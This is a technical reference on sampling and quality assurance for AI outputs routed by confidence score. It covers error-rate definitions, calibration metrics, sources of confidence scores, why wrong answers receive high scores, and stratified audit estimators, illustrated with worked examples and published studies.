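# Sampling and Quality Assurance for AI Outputs Sorted by Confidence: Approval, Correction and High-Confidence Error Rates

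## How confidence-banded review works and what is counted

Confidence-banded review divides work between an AI system and the people who check it. The system gives each output a confidence score, which is meant to rise with the chance that the output is correct. Outputs with high scores go straight into use, and people review the rest. In financial document processing, the part that skips review is called straight-through processing.

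*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes two options for an organisation without confidence scores. It can act on every answer, including the wrong ones, or have people read every answer, which limits it to the number its reviewers can read. As a compromise, an organisation with scores can act on the high-scoring answers and have people read the rest. Reviewers then no longer see the high-scoring answers in their ordinary work, so someone has to check those answers deliberately to find the mistakes among them.

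### One value on its way through

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the example of a fictitious bank statement. One line records a payroll outflow of 480,000.00 rupees, which reduces the balance from 2,610,250.00 to 2,130,250.00. A model reads the amount as a positive 480,000.00, getting the digits right but the sign wrong.

The value then needs a confidence score, which can come from the model itself or from a separate program that examines the output. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, built such a program at the Singapore bank OCBC. It tests whether the print is legible, whether the value is where that field normally appears on such a page, and whether it satisfies rules such as net plus tax equalling gross, then combines the results into one probability. The two scores can differ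 widely. In one test document, a model mistook a printout's time stamp for the issue date and gave it a confidence of 0.943, while the separate program gave it 0.083.

The score puts the value in a confidence band, which is a range of scores. Outputs in the same band get the same handling, and auditors examine them as one group. Some systems have no fine-grained score to divide into ranges. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a system that repeats each extraction several times and labels a figure High if every run agrees, the source plainly concerns the right group of patients, and the model did not have to calculate or infer anything. It labels the figure Medium if the runs only partly agree or the model had to make a small inference.

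The threshold is the score at or above which an output passes without human review. Suppose it is 0.95. If the payroll amount scores 0.97, it is accepted and enters the books with the wrong sign unless another control stops it. In Lonkar's example, a check on the running balance fails, so the value goes to a reviewer whatever its score. With a score of 0.80, it would have gone to a reviewer even without that check. The reviewer sees the value beside the part of the page it came from and approves it, corrects it, or escalates it because the page is ambiguous.

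A field that the model fails to return has no confidence score, so it falls in no band. AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Textract*, documentation for Amazon's document reader, describes a separate rule that sends a form to a person whenever an expected field is missing. Without such a rule, omissions are not counted in any of the rates defined below.

### Three rates and the records behind them

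| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Reviewed outputs that reviewers leave unchanged | All reviewed outputs | The model's original output; the reviewer's action |
| Correction rate | Reviewed outputs that reviewers change or reject | All reviewed outputs | The same, plus the final value |
| High-confidence error rate | Outputs in the highest band that are wrong, whether or not anyone noticed | All outputs in the highest band | The score and band at the time of processing; a careful verdict on a random sample from the band |

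An escalated output counts as neither an approval nor a correction until somebody settles it, so the approval and correction rates add up to 100% only when no cases are open. The log must also keep the model's original value, because if a correction overwrites it, nobody can later tell a corrected output from an approved one. Lonkar recommends logging the versions of the model, the prompt and the threshold in force, the routing decision and its reason, and the reviewer's action with a time stamp. The versions matter because a score of 0.95 from one model may not mean the same as 0.95 from its successor.

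Approval and correction rates come from reviews that people already do. They describe reviewers' decisions, which can be mistaken. Nobody reviews the high-confidence outputs, so to estimate their error rate an organisation has to draw a random audit sample from them, with known selection probabilities. It then has to obtain a reference verdict on each sampled output, which is a judgment of correct or wrong that is reached by the most careful check available and that the audit treats as true.

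Confidence scores are no substitute for measuring the error rate. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) reports an average field confidence of 0.781. If that were a probability of being correct, more than one field in five would be wrong, but a manual check of 20 statements found almost no errors. The sample is small, but errors that frequent would have shown up in it.

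Some studies have audited accepted outputs. *Who labels best?*, a study of data extraction from radiology reports, reports a random audit of 400 fields that a rule-based extractor had passed as valid. The audit found no silent errors, though a very small error rate may remain. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, had three independent annotators judge 149 accepted fields. They found 2 wrong, or 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 4.8%. Automatic grading had put the same configuration's error rate on shop receipts near 10%. Gurram attributes the difference to overly harsh automatic grading, because 21% of the errors it flagged on receipts were correct values. That share would have to be much higher among the accepted fields to bring 10% down to 1.3%, so harsh grading may not be the full explanation. The choice between human and automatic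 grading changed the measured error rate more than the choice of threshold usually would.

### A running example

The following figures are illustrative. A system produces 100,000 outputs a month, each one field from a document, and only outputs in the high-confidence band pass without review.

| Band | Outputs | Share wrong | Wrong outputs | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70,000 | 1% | 700 | Accepted without review |
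| Middle | 20,000 | 8% | 1,600 | Reviewed |
| Low | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 | Reviewed |
| All | 100,000 | 5.3% | 5,300 | |

Coverage, the share of all outputs in the accepted stream, is 70%. Of the 5,300 errors, 700 are in the accepted stream and 4,600 are in the review queue. The queue holds 30,000 outputs, so 15.3% of the outputs reviewers see are wrong. If reviewers made no mistakes, the correction rate would be 15.3% and the approval rate 84.7%.

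After review, the 700 errors would remain, or 0.7% of all outputs. *BatteryLake* (2026), on curating battery-ageing data, gives the general formula. If reviewers are always right, the residual error rate is the error rate of the accepted stream multiplied by coverage, here 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007. Reviewing effort is proportional to one minus coverage.

The overall error rate of 5.3% doesn't match the rate in any of the three bands. It is more than five times the rate in the high band and less than a fifth of the rate in the low one. It also doesn't show how many errors get through. Suppose the score were nearly worthless, with 5% of the high band wrong and 6% of each of the others. The total would still be 3,500 + 1,200 + 600 = 5,300 errors, or 5.3%, but 3,500 of them would pass unseen instead of 700.

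Approval and correction rates are no better as a warning. If the error rate in the high band doubles to 2% while the other bands stay the same, another 700 wrong outputs go into use every month, but the approval and correction rates don't change.

### Fields, documents, cases and costly errors

The example counts fields. A manager who pays invoices probably cares about whole documents, and the two give very different impressions of the same system. If a document has 20 fields and each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it contains at least one error is

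1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.182,

or about 18%. A case made up of three such documents contains an error about 45% of the time.

This result assumes that field errors are independent. With the same 1% of fields wrong, the share of documents containing an error could range from 1%, if the errors filled whole documents, to 20%, if no document had more than one. Gurram found that errors clustered within receipts and forms, enough that a sample of fields gave about as much information as half as many independent fields.

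*VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,777 government forms, measured accuracy by field and by form. The best model got 98.0% of fields right and 82.8% of forms entirely right, while GPT-4o got 94.8% of fields and 64.3% of forms. The models therefore differed by 3.2 points on fields but 18.5 points on forms. The median form had 11 fields, and if GPT-4o's errors were independent, only about 56% of forms that long would be entirely right. Errors clustering in the same forms probably explain part of the gap between 56% and 64.3%, and variation in form length another part.

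Even with the unit fixed, the error rate depends on how it is averaged. Suppose a bank statement has 90 fields, 9 of them wrong, and an invoice has 10 fields, all correct. Counting field by field gives 9 errors in 100, or 9%. Averaging the two documents' error rates gives 5%. Half of the documents contain an error. Lonkar calls the first two measures field-first and document-first and asks evaluators to label which one they report, since long documents dominate the field-first rate but not the document-first rate.

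Review rates also depend on whether fields or documents are counted. A reviewer who changes one field in a 20-field document has a correction rate of 5% by fields and 100% by documents. Coverage is much lower by documents than by fields if a single low-scoring field sends the whole document to a person. At 70% coverage by fields, fewer than one 20-field document in a thousand would pass without review if the scores were independent.

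Severity also changes the figures. Lonkar sorts fields into five classes, from C0 for cosmetic fields to C4 for those critical to safety, compliance or the law. A field's class depends on its use, so a date may be C2 in a search index and C4 where it sets a filing deadline. The critical error rate counts only critical fields in both the numerator and the denominator.

In the running example, suppose 7,000 of the 70,000 outputs in the high band are account numbers and payment amounts, and these contain 210 of the band's 700 errors. The band's error rate is still 1%, but the error rate for these critical fields is 3%. Giving each critical field ten times the weight of any other produces a weighted error rate of (10 × 210 + 490) / (10 × 7,000 + 63,000), or about 1.9%, because the many unimportant fields still dilute the important ones. Lonkar therefore wants a separate limit on critical errors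 that no average can offset.

*DelistBench* (2026), which tests models on completing a database of corporate events, reports a similar result. With one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, the workflow accepted 72.7% of the test records, and only 3.7% of those were wrong, but most were easy negatives, meaning records with no event to report. Across the models tested, the workflow accepted between 2.1% and 18.9% of the positive records, and between 44.4% and 70.6% of those accepted were wrong. The 96% accuracy among the records accepted with Gemini 3.6 Flash would therefore mislead anyone using the database to find events.

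### What the checking is for

People check outputs to catch errors, to estimate error rates, or to produce labels for training. A sample that suits one purpose usually suits the others poorly.

Reviewers catch more errors when they review the outputs most likely to be wrong. In the running example, the low band contains 10% of the outputs and 3,000 of the 5,300 errors, or 57%. A random 10% of the outputs would contain about 530 errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares ways of ranking answers to financial questions by the share of all errors caught for a given amount of reviewing. With 20% of the answers reviewed, ranking by a detector trained on one model's internal states caught 12 percentage points more of the errors than ranking by the model's own estimate that its answer was true. For another model, whose outputs were already informative, the detector only matched the best ranking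 based on outputs.

Estimating an error rate requires a random sample, even though random sampling finds few errors in the high band. At a 1% error rate, a thousand outputs will contain about ten errors. But reviewing only the doubtful outputs cannot measure that rate. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) separated catching errors from estimating their rate. Experts reviewed the 40 items with the lowest confidence and confirmed 35, then reviewed 24 random items from the remainder and confirmed all 24. The pooled result, 59 out of 64, would not be a valid estimate of any rate, because each of the 24 represents many unreviewed items and each of the 40 represents only itself.

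Barzelay and colleagues did much the same when they checked their benchmark's answer key. They reviewed all 428 documents that an automated audit had flagged and a random sample of 60 that it had not. In the roughly 660 fields of those 60 documents, they found 6 errors that the audit had missed. They describe this as a false negative rate below 1%, but strictly it is the error rate among unflagged fields. The share of all errors that the audit missed has a different denominator and could be far larger.

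One configuration can serve both purposes. An example in AWS's documentation sends every pay date scored below 60 out of 100 to a person, along with a random 5% of those scored above 90. As described, it has a hole: values between 60 and 90 get neither review nor sampling. (The review service behind it has taken no new customers since it entered maintenance mode in July 2026, according to AWS's *HumanLoopConfig*.)

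A program that learns to score outputs needs many wrong examples as well as right ones, from every kind of document it will process. It learns little from ten errors in a thousand, so when collecting training labels it makes sense to take extra outputs from unfamiliar layouts or from fields with a history of trouble. Lonkar allows such oversampling in an audit too, provided that the auditors know each item's chance of selection and reweight the results. The training data must also include accepted outputs. Jin and colleagues point to the sample checks that banks must carry out anyway, including those on automatically approved items, as a steady supply of labels for updating the score.

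The same labels should not then be used to certify the result. Gurram trained a flexible scoring model and set its threshold on the same fields, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% among accepted fields. On new documents, the error rate averaged 12.7% and exceeded the target in 95% of trials. When Gurram used separate documents for training and for setting the threshold, the average was 9.2%.

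## Confidence scores, bands and wrong answers with high scores

A confidence score can come from a program that examines outputs, like the one OCBC built. It can also be a number the model writes next to its answer, a summary of the probabilities the model assigned to its words, the rate at which repeated answers agree, or another model's rating of the answer. All of these appear in a log as numbers between 0 and 1, but they measure different things, so a threshold that works for one can be useless for another.

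### Where the numbers come from

Stated confidence is the simplest kind of score. The prompt asks the model for a number along with its answer. Alves and Vermeersch added a field to the output format and told the model to fill it with the probability that its answer was correct. This method needs no extra call and works with any model, but the model generates the number the same way it generates any other text, so the number may not match the model's accuracy.

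Token probabilities come from the generation process itself. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability given everything before it. The usual score is the geometric mean of these probabilities over the N tokens of the answer:

c = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60 give a score of about 0.84. A single doubtful token lowers the score less in a long answer. If 19 tokens have probability 1 and one has probability 0.5, the score is 0.97, even if the doubtful token is a minus sign in front of a payment. The score also depends on which tokens are averaged. When Alves and Vermeersch averaged over the answer alone, the score ranked correct answers above wrong ones 80% of the time. When they averaged over the whole output, four-fifths of which was formatting and explanation, this fell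 to 64%. Chance would give 50%.

To produce an agreement score, the system answers the same question several times with some randomness and groups the answers that mean the same thing. The score is the share of answers in the largest group. If four of five runs return 480,000 and one returns −480,000, the score is 0.8. Five runs cost about five times as much as one and allow only five possible scores. Alves and Vermeersch left agreement scores out of their comparison because of the cost.

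A judging model receives the question, the source text and the answer, and returns a probability that the answer is correct. Alves and Vermeersch had the judge write a one-sentence reason before the probability and did not give it the reference answer. They also tested Laya, a small open model built to return a probability for a yes-or-no question without generating any text.

A classifier needs a stock of past outputs that someone has already marked correct or wrong. If the organisation runs the model itself, the classifier can read the model's internal state, which in this study was a list of 2,304 numbers at the last token. The formula is

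p = σ(w·z + b),

where z is the standardised internal state, w and b are weights learned from the marked outputs, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With the internal states already stored, fitting it took under two minutes. Vendors of closed models don't expose these states, so for such models Alves and Vermeersch used a separate program to turn the source, question and answer into lists of numbers, and trained ordinary classifiers on those.

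### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if its values match observed accuracy, so about 90% of outputs scored 0.9 are correct. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. A common measure is ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

A score can have one of the two properties and entirely lack the other. In the running example, accuracy is 99% in the high band, 92% in the middle band and 70% in the low band, or 94.7% overall. Suppose three scores give the outputs in these bands the following values.

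| Score | High (70,000) | Middle (20,000) | Low (10,000) | Calibration error | ROC-AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.043 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.237 | 0.84 | 0.104 |

Score A gives every output the same score, the overall accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in deciding what to review. Score C is far too low everywhere, but it ranks the outputs in the same order as B. A threshold of 0.7 on C accepts the same 70,000 outputs as a threshold of 0.95 on B.

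The calibration column shows the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the n outputs into bins by score, take the gap between accuracy and average score in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of outputs:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

C's ECE is 0.7 × 0.19 + 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.237. ECE is an insensitive measure for auditing an accepted stream. If the error rate in the high band doubled to 2% while B still gave those outputs a score of 0.99, B's ECE would rise from 0 to only 0.007.

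The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a correct output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (nₘ/n) × (confₘ − accₘ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₘ/n) × (accₘ − ā)²
- uncertainty = ā × (1 − ā)

Here ā is the overall accuracy. Reliability is the calibration error in squared form, so a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far accuracy in the bins departs from the overall accuracy, which is a form of discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on ā. The split is exact if all outputs in a bin have the same score, and approximate otherwise. In the example, uncertainty is 0.0502 for all three scores. B and C both have a resolution of 0.0075, while A has none. C's reliability term is 0.0618, which gives it a worse Brier score than A, even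 though C separates correct outputs from wrong ones to some degree and A does not.

Rescaling would rescue C. Replacing 0.80 with 0.99, 0.60 with 0.92 and 0.30 with 0.70 turns it into B. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a smooth curve to outputs with known verdicts:

p′ = σ(a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b)

As long as a is positive, rescaling keeps the outputs in the same order, so ROC-AUC doesn't change and the same outputs pass at any given coverage. No rescaling can help A, because it turns one value into one other value. Better ranking needs new information, such as the type of document. Fitting separate curves for invoices and handwritten forms can change the order between them, because an invoice and a form with the same original score may end up with different scores.

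### Eight scores compared on one small model

Alves and Vermeersch compared eight scores on one model, Google's Gemma 2 with about 2 billion parameters, compressed to 4-bit precision. The model answered 10,705 test questions, about 98% of them from SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a phrase in a given passage. The other 164 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Automatic grading against reference answers put the model's accuracy at 81%. For each score, they then looked for the threshold at which the accepted answers reached 90%, 95% or 97% accuracy, and recorded the coverage. The last column gives the same measure on six datasets that the classifiers had not seen in training.

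| Score | ROC-AUC | Coverage at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% | At 95%, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on internal state | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% | 20.7% |
| Text classifier, random forest | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Text classifier, XGBoost | 0.80 | 75.2% | 17.8% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Text classifier, linear | 0.80 | 74.6% | 9.0% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% | 0.3% |
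| Laya | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Judging model | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At the 95% target, the classifier that used the model's internal state let 62.1% of answers through without review, and wrong answers among these made up about 3% of all answers. In the review queue, 43% of answers were wrong, compared with 19% overall.

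Four of the scores have a ROC-AUC of 0.80, yet their coverage at 95% accuracy ranges from 9.0% to 22.7%. ROC-AUC averages over every possible threshold, while coverage at a strict accuracy target depends on how many wrong answers are among the highest scores, which an organisation relies on when it skips review. Coverage at the required accuracy is therefore the better figure to ask a vendor for.

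Stated confidence and the judging model failed for a more basic reason: across 10,705 answers, stated confidence took only 8 distinct values and the judge's score only 13, with most answers sharing a single value. A threshold on scores like these accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing. A threshold of 0.5 on stated confidence accepted 91% of the wrong answers.

The two prompted scores looked well calibrated. Their ECE was 0.07, the same as Laya's, while the classifier on the internal state had an ECE of 0.22. The prompted scores achieved this mostly as score A did, by staying close to the overall accuracy. Laya's values spread over a continuous range, but its resolution was less than half that of the internal-state classifier.

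The classifier's raw scores were too low because its training gave correct answers less weight and used questions with a single reference answer. The test questions often had several, which made the grading more lenient. With scores this low, a threshold of only 0.53 was enough for 95% accuracy. Before rescaling, the classifier's Brier score was 0.16, the same as if every answer had been given a score equal to the overall accuracy. Platt scaling cut its ECE to 0.006 and its Brier score to 0.09, the best of the eight, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.15.

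To test each threshold on answers not used to choose it, Alves and Vermeersch split the answers into ten parts, chose the threshold on nine and tested it on the tenth. The internal-state classifier met all three accuracy targets, covering 61.9% of answers at the 95% target. The linear text classifier, set for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2%, an error rate of 5.8% instead of 3%. Its threshold covered only 2.8% of answers, or about 300, of which nine would be wrong at the target accuracy, so a few more or fewer errors are enough to move the threshold. Passing this test does not guarantee that a threshold will meet its target. A guarantee requires the methods described later under threshold setting.

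Performance fell further on new material. The six unseen datasets held 8,724 questions about biomedical abstracts, film plots, school reading tests and other texts, and the model answered 65% of them correctly. The internal-state classifier still ranked answers fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.83, but at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the share of wrong answers among those accepted rose from 5% to 12%. Even with new thresholds chosen for these datasets, coverage fell to 39.1%, 20.7% and 9.0% at the three accuracy targets. These coverage figures are best cases, because the same answers were used to choose and test each threshold. The model's lower accuracy and a shift in the scores both contributed to the decline, but their effects cannot be separated with these data.

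It is hard to say how much of this carries over to a large commercial model reading invoices. The stated confidence and the judge's scores came from the same 2-billion-parameter model, and a bigger one may rate answers better. The classifiers learned from about 75,000 automatically graded answers, more than most organisations will have, and a more accurate model would produce fewer errors to learn from. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain outside SQuAD. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, the judge had the highest ROC-AUC, at 0.66 against 0.62 for the internal-state classifier, but the margins of error overlap heavily. Both authors work for Egen AI, a consulting company that sells AI services and paid for the study, and their code is not public. The coverage figures are not reliable enough for a business case, but the tests are worth copying. They involve counting the distinct values,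 measuring coverage at the required accuracy, and checking the threshold on fresh outputs and again on new kinds of document.

### Why wrong answers get high scores

Some scores are high for nearly every output. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the on-device language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple offers to app developers. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and separated right answers from wrong ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Of 3,019 short answers with a stated confidence of at least 80, 2,161 were graded wrong. Grading required an exact match after tidying up the text, so some of these may be right answers in different words. They also trained a classifier on 15 features that a user can see, such as length and hedging, but its ROC-AUC was only 0.55, so someone who reads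 such answers without checking them against a source has almost no way to tell which are wrong.

Much larger models also give high scores to wrong answers. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six leading models 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents, three times each. When the folder contained only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, and 17% of them were wrong. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, the six models together produced 167 wrong answers that came with a numerical confidence score. Of these, 120 (72%) had a confidence of at least 80, and only 15 were below 50.

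In Sánchez's audit, 72% is the share of wrong answers that had high scores. It matches the Apple model's figure only by coincidence, because that figure is the share of high-scoring outputs that were wrong. Sánchez's counts by confidence range show that 659 answers scored at least 80, and 18% of them were wrong. Of the 564 answers that scored from 90 to 100, 86 were wrong, or 15%. Only the 15% is a high-confidence error rate as this reference uses the term.

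The 72% also depended heavily on the grading. The original grader looked for an expected string, so it rejected right answers that had a date in another format or a company's legal name instead of its ticker symbol. An automated regrading accepted many such answers, which reduced the number of wrong answers and lowered the share of them with a confidence of at least 80 to about 50%. That implies at most about 84 confident errors instead of 120. Sánchez rightly calls the second scoring provisional, since he found 4 unjustified upgrades in a blind check of 34 answers that it had upgraded to correct. Confident errors are numerous under either scoring, but their share of wrong answers is very uncertain. Mistaken reference verdicts can distort the results of any audit in the same way.

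Confident wrong answers arise partly because many workflows force the model to answer. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini on 532 yes-or-no factual questions. When the model had to answer, 36.1% of its answers were wrong. It stated a confidence above 0.8 in about 58% of those errors, or 21.1% of all answers. When the prompt allowed it to decline questions that were too vague, confident wrong answers fell to 2.8% of all questions, but the model answered only 42.7% of the questions. The question set is small, and Okutomi wrote and labelled it without independent annotators.

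Agreement between repeated answers separates right answers from wrong ones better than a saturated confidence score does. For the Apple model, agreement over five runs had a ROC-AUC of 0.75 on factual questions and 0.79 on arithmetic problems, against 0.53 and 0.52 for stated confidence. When Pandey and colleagues withheld answers on which the runs disagreed, accuracy rose from 42.7% on all 103 factual questions to 82.8% on those still answered, but coverage fell to 28.2%.

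Those leftover errors are the ones on which repeated runs agree. Agreement works as a score only if wrong answers vary from run to run, and many don't. Okutomi looked for signs that confident errors are fragile by adding small random disturbances to the input of three open models and measuring how far their internal states moved. In each model, Okutomi compared 40 questions that gpt-4.1-mini had confidently answered wrong with 40 it had confidently answered right, and found no clear difference. This is weak evidence, since the errors came from one model and the measurements from others, but it doesn't support the idea that confident errors are fragile. Different models can also make the same mistake, which limits the use of a second model as a check.

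A model is especially likely to repeat the same wrong answer when it is given the wrong evidence. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model answers from passages fetched from a document store. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) gives the example of a question about which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion, a monument at Abydos in Egypt, honours. The correct answer is Seti I, but the system answered Ramesses II, the pharaoh of a neighbouring temple, in all five runs. Each run had received the same misleading evidence, so the repetition tested only how consistently the model read it. Similarly, if a document-processing system passed the model last year's contract, five runs would agree on last year's price.

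Julka measured how common such unanimous errors are, using GPT-4o-mini and six sets of questions. With ordinary retrieval by text similarity, 59% of 280 wrong answers showed no disagreement over five runs. With a system that follows links between named people, places and things, 42% of 339 wrong answers showed none. The second figure varied widely by dataset, from 1 of 12 errors on clinical questions to 18 of 27 on a set answered with yes, no or maybe, where unanimity is easier to reach by chance. More runs helped only a little. On one dataset, going from five runs to twenty lowered the share of unanimous errors under ordinary retrieval from 79% to 68%.

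Not all of these errors come from bad evidence, since a model can be consistently wrong even when given correct evidence, so Julka treats the figures as an upper limit on errors caused by bad evidence. Missing evidence doesn't seem to be the main cause in the link-following system. Of its 141 unanimous errors, 89 had a record of what the system retrieved, and in all 89 it had retrieved something.

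A score can catch some of these errors if it is based on the evidence as well as the answer. In the Osireion case, a separate contradiction check flagged the answer because the retrieved passages contradicted it. Julka tested a rule that accepts an answer only if the runs agree, the passages support it, and the links between the named entities lead to it. Accuracy among accepted answers was 91.9%, against 69.7% for accepting everything, but only 7.7% of answers qualified. On the datasets not used to tune the rule, accuracy was 81.6%. The rule accepts too few answers and lets through too many errors for most automatic acceptance, though the separate checks could help decide which outputs people see first.

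### Drawing the band edges

Band edges can be fixed scores, such as 0.80 and 0.95, or quantiles, which give each band a chosen share of the outputs. In the running example, quantile edges would put the top 70% of outputs in the high band, the next 20% in the middle band and the rest in the low band.

When the band edges are fixed scores, outputs with the same score always get the same treatment, and a sudden change in the size of a band is a useful sign that something has changed. But the bands can be very uneven in size. With edges at 60, 80 and 90, all 123 of GPT-5.6-sol's answers on the smaller folder fell in one band.

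Quantiles give bands of predictable size and work even when scores are on an unusual scale, as with the internal-state classifier, for which 0.53 was a high score. But an organisation that recalculates them every month will accept the top 70% of outputs even in a month when most scans are illegible. It is safer to calculate the quantiles once, on data from a representative period, and keep the resulting score cutoffs until someone deliberately revises them. Outputs with equal scores should stay in the same band, so if the score has only eight distinct values, there may be no possible cutoff near 70%.

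Most workflows can use both methods. The threshold for automatic acceptance should be a fixed value, chosen for the error rate above it. Quantiles can then divide the accepted outputs into smaller bands for auditing, which helps because errors tend to be concentrated just above the threshold. Suppose that, of the 70,000 accepted outputs in the running example, the 10,000 with the lowest scores have a 4% error rate and the other 60,000 have a 0.5% error rate. That makes 400 + 300 = 700 errors, which matches the example's overall rate of 1%. An audit that treats all accepted outputs as one group would report the 1% but would not show that a seventh of the outputs contain more than half of the errors.

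Narrow bands are useful only if each contains enough outputs. In Sánchez's audit with the full folder, Anthropic's Fable 5 was right on all 5 answers with a confidence from 60 to 79 and on 65% of the 26 from 80 to 89. These figures don't establish that accuracy was higher at lower confidence, because five correct answers out of five are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 48% to 100% (95% confidence interval). Two neighbouring bands with so few outputs are better merged.

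Some types of document need their own band edges. Alves and Vermeersch applied the same classifier, with the same threshold of 0.5, to six unseen datasets. On one set, where the answers are facts stated in a short sentence, it accepted 94% of the correct answers, and 6% of the answers it accepted were wrong. On textbook questions, it accepted only 21% of the correct answers. On the DROP set, a quarter of the accepted answers were wrong. A single threshold would send most of the correct textbook answers to review unnecessarily and pass far too many wrong answers from DROP. The pooled error rate of 12% does not represent either set.

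Splitting every band by every type, however, soon leaves too few outputs in each cell. Ten types and three bands make 30 cells, and if one type contributes 500 outputs a month to the high band and 1% are wrong, there are only five errors a month to find. It makes sense to split types where audits have found different error rates at the same score, and to pool types with similar rates. A new type has no measured error rate at any score, so it should start in the review queue. Whoever sets the band edges should do so before seeing the audit results that will be reported by band. Otherwise it is too easy to move an edge just above a cluster of errors and report a lower error rate for the high band than the next month's outputs will have.

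## Drawing the audit sample across confidence bands

In the running example, reviewers check 30,000 outputs a month and, if they make no mistakes, find 4,600 errors. The queue's 15.3% error rate is higher than the whole system's because the queue holds only the lower-scoring outputs. Applying it to all 100,000 outputs would give about 15,300 errors, when the true number is 5,300. Dividing the 4,600 errors by all 100,000 outputs gives 4.6%, which is too low because it counts every accepted output as correct.

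Both mistakes are forms of verification bias, which arises when an output's chance of being checked depends on its score and the analysis ignores this. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes described the bias in 1983 for medical tests, where patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination.

Adding random checks of accepted outputs doesn't remove the bias unless the analysis also weights them. Suppose auditors check a random 5% of the high band, or 3,500 outputs, and find 35 errors. Pooling these checks with the queue's gives 4,635 errors in 33,500 checks, or 13.8%. But each audited output from the high band represents 20 outputs, so the 35 errors represent 700. Adding the queue's 4,600 gives the correct total of 5,300 errors, or 5.3% of all 100,000 outputs.

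Drawing the sample at random matters as much as weighting it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) calculates how low or high the overall error rate could be if nothing is known about the unchecked outputs. With only the queue checked, the rate could be anywhere from 4.6% to 74.6%. Checking another 3,500 outputs narrows this only to between 4.6% and 71.1% if nobody knows how the auditors chose them. If the auditors chose them at random, probability theory allows a far narrower estimate.

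### The stratified estimator

In a stratified sample, auditors draw outputs at random within each band and weight the results by the size of the band. Let N be the number of outputs, N_h the number in band h, and W_h = N_h/N the band's share. If auditors check n_h outputs from the band and find that a share ê_h of them are wrong, the estimate of the overall error rate is

ê = Σ W_h × ê_h

Suppose auditors check 410 outputs from the high band, 320 from the middle and 270 from the low, and find 4, 26 and 81 errors. The estimated overall error rate is 0.7 × 0.98% + 0.2 × 8.1% + 0.1 × 30% = 5.3%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 111 / 1,000 = 11.1%.

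The estimator is unbiased because the share wrong in a random sample from a band, averaged over all possible samples, equals the band's error rate, e_h. The weighted sum of the sample shares therefore averages Σ W_h × e_h, which is the overall error rate.

Its variance follows in three steps. A single check comes out as 1 (wrong) with probability e_h and 0 otherwise, so it has variance e_h(1 − e_h). Averaging n_h checks divides the variance by n_h, and multiplying the average by W_h multiplies the variance by W_h². Since the draws in different bands are independent, the variances add up:

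Var(ê) = Σ W_h² × (1 − n_h/N_h) × S_h²/n_h, with S_h² ≈ e_h(1 − e_h)

The factor 1 − n_h/N_h is the finite-population correction. It accounts for auditors never drawing the same output twice, so that each check leaves one fewer output unknown. With 1,000 checks in 100,000 outputs the correction hardly matters, so it is left out of the standard errors below, which are the square roots of the variances.

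The confidence score only sorts outputs into bands before the draw and doesn't appear in either formula, so it need not be calibrated, as Choi and colleagues point out. Even randomly assigned bands would give an unbiased estimate, though with no gain in precision. The method does require auditors to fix the bands before they see any verdicts, know how many outputs each band contains, and draw at random within each band.

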